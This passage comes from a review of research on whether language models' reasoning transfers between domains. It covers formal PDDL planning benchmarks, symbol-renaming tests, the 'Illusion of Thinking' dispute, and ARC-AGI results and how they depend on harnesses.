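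The result doesn't show that chess itself was the cause. The model saw many examples of step-by-step reasoning before it began to practise, and imitating reasoning of any kind could help with mathematics or logic. Studies of chess lessons for children had the same problem until researchers added groups that learned checkers or Go. A better control would be a copy of the model trained on the same amount of reasoning, generated by the same source models, about another subject.

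### What the base model already supplied

All the language models in these experiments had broad pretraining, which almost certainly included mathematics, puzzles and explanations of how to plan. A game agent trained from scratch lacks this background. Xie and colleagues trained one, a small network, to generate their Snake positions, with rewards of +1 for reaching an apple and −1 for dying. It takes in a grid of numbers representing the board over four time steps and outputs a probability for each of four moves. It learned the same game as the language model, but it cannot read a geometry question or write an answer.

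In other games too, specialist programs played far better than language models, but only the language models improved at other tasks. None of the 13 language models that Liu and colleagues evaluated could beat Maia-1100, a chess program that plays like a human amateur, but Maia can't attempt a logic puzzle. In Sokoban, the planning network trained from scratch could solve a 40 by 40 level after its developers adjusted it, while the language model in *lmgame-Bench* scored 24.2 on 6 by 6 levels after training.

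This difference exists partly because language models can read and write text. For a fair comparison, researchers could give a game-playing network new input and output layers and test whether it learns mathematics faster than an untrained network. The closest experiments trained models on cellular automata and brackets before training them on language, and the benefits were mostly small.

Differences between base models are more direct evidence of how much pretraining contributes. When Pang and Wang tried their many-answer problems on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reached only 27.1% accuracy on the familiar kind, compared with about 91% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A newer Qwen model reached 97.8% after just 20 training steps. The problems and rewards were the same for all three models, so most of the difference must come from what the models could already do. That would also fit the opposite effects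 of mathematics training on Qwen and Gemma.

Game training may likewise draw on abilities the model already had. When Xie and colleagues allowed many attempts at each problem in a visual mathematics test, the base model eventually solved more problems than the game-trained version. Training on Snake had made correct answers more frequent without extending the range of problems the model could solve. The game still mattered, since the model improved only when the rewards identified good moves and not when they were random.

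The same caution applies to models trained on formal planning languages or office work, which also start from broad pretraining. Rewarding a narrow system such as Fremtind's fraud detector for better predictions could make it better at detecting fraud, but it has no planning strategies for the rewards to strengthen.

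## Formal planning problems inside and outside the training domains

Training on mathematics or Snake can improve a model's planning only indirectly, but researchers have also trained and tested language models on planning itself, using problems written in a formal language. These problems are grouped into domains, such as stacking blocks or running a lift. A researcher can train a model on some domains, test it on others, and have a program check every answer.

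### A problem with three blocks

The standard language for writing planning problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file lists the kinds of fact that can be true and the available actions. A problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. Together, the two files supply everything the formal definition of planning requires.

In the Blocksworld domain, a robot hand moves one block at a time. Suppose block C is on top of A, while A and B are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The problem file would contain:

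start: (on C A) (on-table A) (on-table B) (clear C) (clear B) (hand-empty)

goal: (on A B) (on B C)

"Clear" means that nothing is on top of the block. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before the hand can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds or deletes. Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026), in *GenePlan*, write this with sets. An action a is possible in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to

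s′ = (s \ deleted facts) ∪ added facts

Picking up B, for example, requires (clear B), (on-table B) and (hand-empty). It deletes all three and adds (holding B).

The shortest plan has six actions: take C off A, put C on the table, pick up B, put it on C, pick up A, and put it on B. Putting A on B first would achieve half the goal, but the hand would then have to take A off again to move B onto C.

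Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A program called VAL goes through a plan action by action, checks that each action's preconditions hold, updates the state, and then tests whether the goal is true. It accepts any valid plan, even one that looks nothing like a reference answer, and rejects plans that only sound sensible. Researchers can therefore generate thousands of new tasks and score the answers without human judgement.

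### Renaming every symbol

In 2022 and 2023, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University used problems like these to argue that language models can't plan. Its test set, PlanBench, included Blocksworld tasks that had at most five blocks and could be solved in 16 actions or fewer, but the models of the time could not solve them reliably. In 2024, the group proposed that language models should suggest plans and separate verifiers should check them.

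Even a correct plan was weak evidence of planning, because a model that had read many explanations of block-stacking might be imitating them. Renaming became the key test. It replaces every meaningful name in both files with an arbitrary one, so (on A B) might become (p3 o1 o2). The problem's structure stays the same, so a classical planner, which doesn't use the meanings of words, does equally well on both versions. Early language models failed almost completely after renaming, which suggested they had depended on the words.

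*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-72B on the same 40 small Blocksworld tasks five times, replacing more of the names of facts and actions each time.

| Names replaced | Valid plans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

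The model attempted every task, but more and more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions. With 40 tasks, the differences between neighbouring rows could easily be due to chance. The overall fall, from 27 solved tasks to 16, is harder to attribute to chance because the tasks never changed. Still, the model solved 16 tasks with no meaningful names, so it wasn't relying only on familiar words.

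### Frontier models against classical planners

A much harder test of whether language models can plan gave the opposite result. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 actions. The 2026 version of the paper includes models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

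Each model received the two PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The classical planners, which search systematically through possible states, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

| Planner or model | Solved, original names | Solved, renamed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
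| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks. That lead is too small to show which is better, since the model attempted each task only once. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks and GPT-5 solved more than half, so the old claim that language models can't plan is out of date, and stronger models have come out since the study. Renaming also matters less than it did. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks after renaming and GPT-5 solved 26% fewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer.

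The results by domain are much less even. The last column shows whether Gemini identified the domain in its written reasoning after the names had changed.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |
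| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile (painting a floor in a pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |

Gemini's overall lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan mostly repeats the same short routine. On the other six domains combined, Gemini solved 156 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. Gemini often used a routine in Blocksworld too, putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers. This works for any number of blocks but wastes moves. The test accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

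Sokoban may be difficult for Gemini because some pushes can't be undone, so no simple routine is safe. That can't fully explain the weak domains, because Miconic, which involves running a lift, does have a simple routine. All three classical planners solved every Miconic task, while Gemini missed nine. Some of those tasks need very long plans, which give a model more chances to make a mistake.

Gemini often recognised a renamed domain, such as Sokoban, from its structure alone, so it may have been drawing on memory of these domains. But after renaming, it solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognised and seven fewer in the four it never did, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its success. A model might also recognise a domain without naming it in its output. All eight domains were public before Gemini's training, so they probably weren't new to it, although the tasks were.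 The study is therefore strong evidence that a model can solve new and very large problems, and weaker evidence that it can plan in a domain it has never encountered.

The language models need far more computing resources than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Gemini's reasoning was much longer for the renamed tasks and sometimes reached the model's limit of 65,536 tokens.

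Having a model write one planning program for a whole domain can take less computation than having it plan each problem separately. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) gave models a domain file and two example problems and had them write Python programs that choose the next action. Used alone, the best programs solved all 90 test problems in each of six domains out of ten, but none in Sokoban or Floortile. When the system used other generated programs to guide a search where that worked better, it solved 630 of the 900 problems, compared with 557 for the classical planner LAMA, although some of its delivery plans were up to 100 times worse than LAMA's.

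After renaming, the programs that estimated the distance to the goal solved at least three more problems in three domains and at least three fewer in two. Murray and colleagues improved such programs through repeated rounds of selection and rewriting by GPT-4o. In eight domains, two of them new, the programs scored 0.91 for plan quality, close to the 0.93 of the best classical planners, at an average cost of $1.82 per domain.

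### A small model outside its training domains

Training on formal planning can also produce a very narrow skill. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to imitate a classical planner's solutions to 40,000 problems from ten domains. On new problems from those domains, 82.9% of the model's plans were valid, but it produced no valid plans on 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

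The model's plans for the new domains still had correct PDDL syntax and mostly respected the preconditions, but they went in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had apparently learned something about what makes an action possible, but not how to choose actions that lead to an unfamiliar goal.

The researchers then tried three variations. In the first, they gave the symbols new names for every problem. In the second, they removed the time stamps and brackets from the plans. In the third, they took a model trained briefly on this shorter format and replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, using rewards from VAL. A valid plan earned 1, a sequence of actions that could be carried out but missed the goal earned 0.1, and a sequence that broke a precondition earned −0.1.

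| Version | Ten trained domains | Blocksworld | Maintenance | Two new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 90% | 98% | 0% |
| Renamed | 71.4% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shorter format | 72.2% | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Shorter format, rewards from VAL | 78.1% | 92% | 98% | 0% |

Removing some punctuation cut the Blocksworld score from 90% to 4%, although the plans meant the same thing. A model with a general planning method shouldn't be so sensitive to how it writes the answer. Training with rewards from VAL restored most of the lost score but did not improve results in the new domains. The rewards came only from problems in the ten training domains, where a shortcut that works in one domain receives as much reward as a strategy that works in all of them.

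In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in predicting what an action will do, a simpler skill that planning depends on. They used a language model to turn descriptions of states and actions into lists of numbers, and trained a small network on those numbers to pick the next state from 128 candidates. The table shows how often the right state was among the network's top five choices, which would happen 3.9% of the time by chance.

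| Tested on | Right state in top five |
|---|---|
| Problems seen in training | 99.7% |
| New problems in a known domain | 54.6% |
| A new domain, after training on eight others | 9.2% |
| A new domain, after training on one other | 6.6% |

The best transfer between a single pair of domains was from running a ferry to delivering packages, at 22.3%. Both involve carrying things between places, so common elements again seem to explain the transfer. The first two rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the wrong candidates were harder to rule out on new problems.

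This experiment tests the small network and its numerical inputs more than it tests language models. Those inputs reflected the wording of a description more than the role of each object. Replacing them with simple counts of short letter sequences raised accuracy on new problems in three known domains from 56.8% to 79.4%. A symbolic method that treated objects as interchangeable variables got 99.8%, so the training data contained enough information to learn the rules of those domains.

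The team also gave GPT-5.4 the same choice of 128 states, without any training on the domain. Its first choice was right 44% of the time for the ferry and 92% for package delivery. On problems it had seen, the small network's first choice was right 99.0% of the time for the ferry and 96.3% for package delivery, but on new ferry problems it was right only 12.0% of the time.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

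The best-known argument that reasoning models can't plan in general comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size could be increased gradually. These were Blocksworld, a puzzle about swapping rows of checkers, the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

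In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. For the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks, or 255 moves. Near that point the models also began to reason less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle didn't help. The paper concludes that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks".

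Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, objects that the test was unfair in two ways:

- The models had to list every move. At about ten tokens per move, a tower of 15 disks needs some 330,000 tokens, but the models' limit was 64,000.
- River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three has no solution. The models scored zero for failing to do something impossible.

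Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate.

The objection about River Crossing was correct, and the current version of the Apple paper leaves out those puzzles and towers of more than 12 disks. The token limit can't explain the failures on smaller towers. An eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens, and the models typically made their first mistake after about 40 moves. Lawsen accepts that the failures began well below the limit and suggests that models stop early to keep their answers short, but that wouldn't explain illegal moves.

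*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks, often moving them back and forth without breaking any rules.

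Results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which can require 200 correct moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. Solution length is therefore a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty, as it was for the long but repetitive plans in Childsnack.

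The corrected results support a narrower conclusion than Apple's. The 2025 models failed to carry out long procedures by hand, where small errors add up. But models that could write a correct general program for the puzzle had a general method, even if they couldn't follow it reliably. Models have since managed longer procedures. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 actions for the lift problem.

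### Size, pretraining or reasoning?

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved tasks in all eight domains without special training on them, while Qwen3-1.7B solved none outside the ten domains it was trained on. Gemini is presumably far larger, had broader pretraining, and reasons at length before it answers. One or more of these differences could explain the gap.

Researchers have come closest to isolating the effect of long reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, giving both versions the same total number of tokens. They made the same comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without the training in reasoning. Reasoning made little difference or hurt performance on the easiest puzzles, helped on those of medium difficulty, and didn't prevent failure on the hardest. Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, learned to write out the plan immediately.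 The puzzles Shojaee and colleagues used are all well known, so their comparison shows that reasoning helps with harder problems but doesn't show that it carries a skill into a new domain.

The evidence on model size is weaker. In the experiments by Shlomi and colleagues, accuracy on new problems in known domains rose from 26.8% with a language model of 110 million parameters to 54.6% with one of 70 billion, but the models also differed in design and training data. Size isn't enough by itself, because Qwen2.5-72B failed on most of the small renamed tasks despite being about 40 times larger than Qwen3-1.7B. A more controlled experiment would train several sizes of one model on the same domains, with and without written reasoning, and test them on newly invented domains.

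Nobody has isolated the effect of broad pretraining either. Qwen3-1.7B was broadly pretrained before it was trained on the 40,000 planning problems, so breadth doesn't guarantee transfer in a model that small. The later training may have erased useful abilities, as training to imitate mathematics solutions did in other Qwen models. Belcamino and colleagues compared the trained versions with each other, not with the original model, so their results can't show whether this happened. The results do rule out positive transfer, because the trained versions scored 0% in new domains and the original model couldn't have scored lower. Belcamino and colleagues also suggest that ten training domains may be too few. In the regression experiments, networks needed thousands of different tasks before they could solve new ones.

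Transfer looks much better when the model doesn't have to find the plan. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a model that chooses which of 21 specialised agents should work on a problem next, while the classical planner Fast Downward searches for the plan. After training on seven domains, the model's success rates on four new domains were within about five to eight percentage points of its rates on the training domains. The largest drops came in domains with renamed or misleading vocabulary. On the longest problems, the model often chose the right agent, but Fast Downward ran out of time or memory before finding a plan.

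## Unfamiliar environments whose rules and goals are not given

A model planning in PDDL can read the possible actions, their effects and the goal from two files. In the ARC-AGI tests, it has to work out some or all of these. Chollet published the first version in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which develops the tests and runs yearly competitions.

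### Finding a rule from a few grids

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the one rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a made-up example, each input grid contains two solid blocks and the output is a single coloured cell.

| | Left block | Right block | Answer |
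|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | red, 6 cells | blue, 3 cells | red |
| Second pair | yellow, 4 cells | blue, 9 cells | blue |
| New grid | green, 5 cells | red, 7 cells | ? |

The rule "copy the colour of the bigger block" fits both pairs, while "copy the colour of the left block" fits only the first, so the answer is red. Real puzzles have up to 900 cells and ten colours, and those in ARC-AGI-2 often need several steps. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and five minutes on one from ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the third version.

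Language models did badly on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public training puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, and the best entry in that year's competition scored 24% (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In the next competition, whose results came out on 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85%, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The commercial model GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% in November (ARC Prize, *Results*).

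Some of this progress probably came from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat. The *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that this has happened with leading models, deliberately or not. In one test, the puzzles contained only numbers and the prompt didn't mention ARC, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colours in its reasoning, calling 3 green and 6 magenta. This shows that the model had seen ARC data in training, but not how much its score depended on that data. According to Faisal, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

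### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 turn-based games. The model is told that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and which actions are available. These can include five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. The model also sees the screen, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. It isn't told what the actions do or what counts as winning.

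One public game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to press keys to find out what moves, learn how the guards and patrols behave, work out what completes the level, and then plan a safe route. The foundation calls these four abilities exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. In formal planning terms, the player knows the actions A but has to discover the transition function T and the goal states G.

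The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, and tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games. They also considered two of their games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. Another 55, the semi-private set, are used to test commercial models, and the last 55 are for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones, and most of their mechanics are different.

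### How the score uses human players

ARC-AGI-3 measures how few actions a player needs, as well as how many levels it completes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for a completed level as

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The human number is the median number of actions taken by first-time players who finished that level. A game's score is an average weighted by level number, so later levels count for more.

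| Level | AI's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5 | not finished | 0 | 5 |

The AI scores 4.75 / 15 = 32%, although it finished four of the five levels. The overall result is the average across games.

A typical person would score far below 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that members of the public completed 145 of their 342 attempts at the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed another. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans because at least two people finished each one.

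Thinking, taking notes and running code don't count as actions. A player who has worked out the rules can therefore simulate thousands of plans without lowering the score, much as AlphaZero does with the known rules of chess.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table shows how quickly scores rose in 2026 and how much they depended on the harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and a loop for acting.

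| Month | System | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | Public | NVIDIA's AVO | 100% |
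| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 100% |
| December | Tufa Labs' competition entry | Fully private | Its own | 72.6% |

The higher July score for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest part of the history once the total passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history. The score tripled, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

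Chollet accepted the settings as fair because they are available to every customer and OpenAI did not develop them for this test. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now reports scores for its standard harness and for a "Provider Adapter", which uses the developer's own way of preserving reasoning and compressing history.

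Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two models had used different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

NVIDIA (2026) presents a similar comparison for AVO, an agent system it first used to optimise programs for graphics chips. AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor that intervenes when progress stalls. With AVO, Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the public games. NVIDIA compares this 100% score with the model's 30% baseline, which came from the harder semi-private games. ARC Prize keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard because developers can study those games beforehand. To demonstrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100% on them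 by replaying human play.

A harness tuned to particular games may not help with others. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, and tried the harnesses on the other games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one, but on another game it scored 0% either way.

### The rules that Astra wrote down

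GPT-6 Astra's notes are unusually informative about how it played. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model reduced each game to a shorthand it made up as it played, with symbols for objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans.

In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls to rotate mechanisms and change their length. Astra recorded the current lengths and which cell to click for each change. It then wrote plans, such as extending the colour 8 mechanism to length 3, retracting the colour 10 mechanism to length 2, and then shortening the colour 8 mechanism to length 1. In another game, its notes included "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, whether it is carrying anything, and its direction.

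These notes contain the elements of a world model and the information that search needs. Astra built such a model more explicitly in a separate trial with PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. For the maze game tu93, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for fighting guards and another for predicting patrols. A fourth program checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

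Altering one of Astra's notes to see whether it plays differently would be the equivalent of changing a disc in the Othello network. ARC Prize doesn't report such a test, so some of the notes could be commentary that the model didn't rely on. But the quality of Astra's play would be hard to explain without some accurate model of the rules. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

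This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it won. Its analysis found instead that leading models tend either to fail to learn how a game works or to learn it and then play about as efficiently as people. But the scoring does not account for the cost of running the models. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses.

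### Why a planner needs its history

In chess, the current board contains almost everything a player needs to choose a move. In an unfamiliar game, the best action also depends on what earlier actions revealed about the rules and the goal. If h is the history of screens and actions so far, the player has to plan using

P(T, G | h)

which is the probability of each possible combination of rules T and goals G, given that history. A player who forgets both h and the conclusions drawn from it has to start guessing again.

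July's standard harness limited the history to 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 screens, though a single level can take people 50 actions. The model kept its short visible notes and recent moves but lost the reasoning behind them. A model can lose a plan this way, just as it can lose a rule. If it works out ten steps, takes the first and forgets the other nine, it has to find the plan again at every turn and may find a different one. The chess model that Ruoss and colleagues trained had this weakness in winning positions.

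ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
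| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Retaining what it had already worked out helped more than reasoning longer at each turn.

The score under the standard harness was also higher with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward to the next turn. The Provider Adapter both preserves reasoning and compresses history, so these results can't show how much each contributes.

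Memory alone isn't enough to win the games. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had both settings and scored only 38.3% on the easier set. Deciding what to write down also takes skill, and newer models seem better at it. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%.

The competition entries had to supply their own memory. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 using an open model on a single graphics card, without internet access. Its agents test ideas about a game with short bursts of actions. They save confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, so they don't lose them when the model's input fills up. The list of ruled-out hypotheses is particularly useful because nothing on the screen would stop an agent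 from testing them again.

### General learning, or practice on similar games?

The harness can't fully explain Astra's success. The Provider Adapter supplies no knowledge of the games, and Astra scored 62.7% even with the minimal standard harness, compared with 0.5% for the best model in March.

Training on similar games is harder to rule out. A developer could generate thousands of small games in the same format and reward a model for winning them, as the foundation believes developers did with the grid puzzles. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't disclose whether the training included games like these. Frieder reports that no weights in the competition system were trained on the test games, but that one selected submission for each test used weights from reinforcement learning.

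Skill at the grid puzzles was not enough for the games. ARC Prize lists scores on both tests but doesn't state which harness each model used.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score almost the same on the puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. The gap on the games could come from the harness, from practice on games, or from training on other multi-step work, such as programming. If training on programming caused it, this would be far transfer. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on programming and another on games, then comparing both with a copy trained on neither.

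At the launch, the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* report argued that reasoning models work only in domains where they have enough background knowledge and where training can provide exact feedback on answers. Astra then succeeded at games designed to require almost no knowledge. Either the claim was too pessimistic, or Astra had learned about such games in training and the claim could still be right.

Astra completed dozens of private games that the designers had made different from each other and from the public ones, so even if it did practise on similar games, it learned something much broader than the Go programs' defences against particular rings. This is strong evidence that a single model can acquire new skills quickly within this format, but weaker evidence about what it would do elsewhere.

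Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, takes a similar view. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive and says its use of symbolic world models vindicates him. But he thinks it is unknown how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

### A hidden goal is still a fixed goal

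ARC Prize calls Astra's results a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim that the model is AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The reason it gives is that the games have a narrow format, with "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals".

Each part of that description makes planning easier. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so one careful experiment can settle a question about the rules. A company fighting fraud doesn't have such stable rules, because fraudsters adapt when it blocks them. The games also have only a few possible actions, and people can finish most of them within minutes. A mistake wastes a few moves, or at worst requires a restart.

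The biggest difference between ARC-AGI-3 and open-ended planning is who sets the goal. An ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover a goal that the designers have already chosen, and the game confirms success by moving to the next level. A company planning how to deal with fraud has to weigh conflicting goals itself, and there is no built-in correct answer for it to find by exploring.

ARC Prize is working on a fourth version for early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

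## Long and open-ended work

An ARC-AGI-3 game is short and has a fixed goal, whereas a research project can take months, and somebody has to decide what it should achieve. Long work requires remembering the goal and noticing and fixing mistakes. Open-ended work also requires deciding what is worth doing. A model can be good at carrying out a long project but bad at choosing a worthwhile one, or the reverse.

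### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then pⁿ.

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

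Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a small gain on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Sinha, Arun and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that slowing progress on short tests can therefore hide rapid progress on long tasks.

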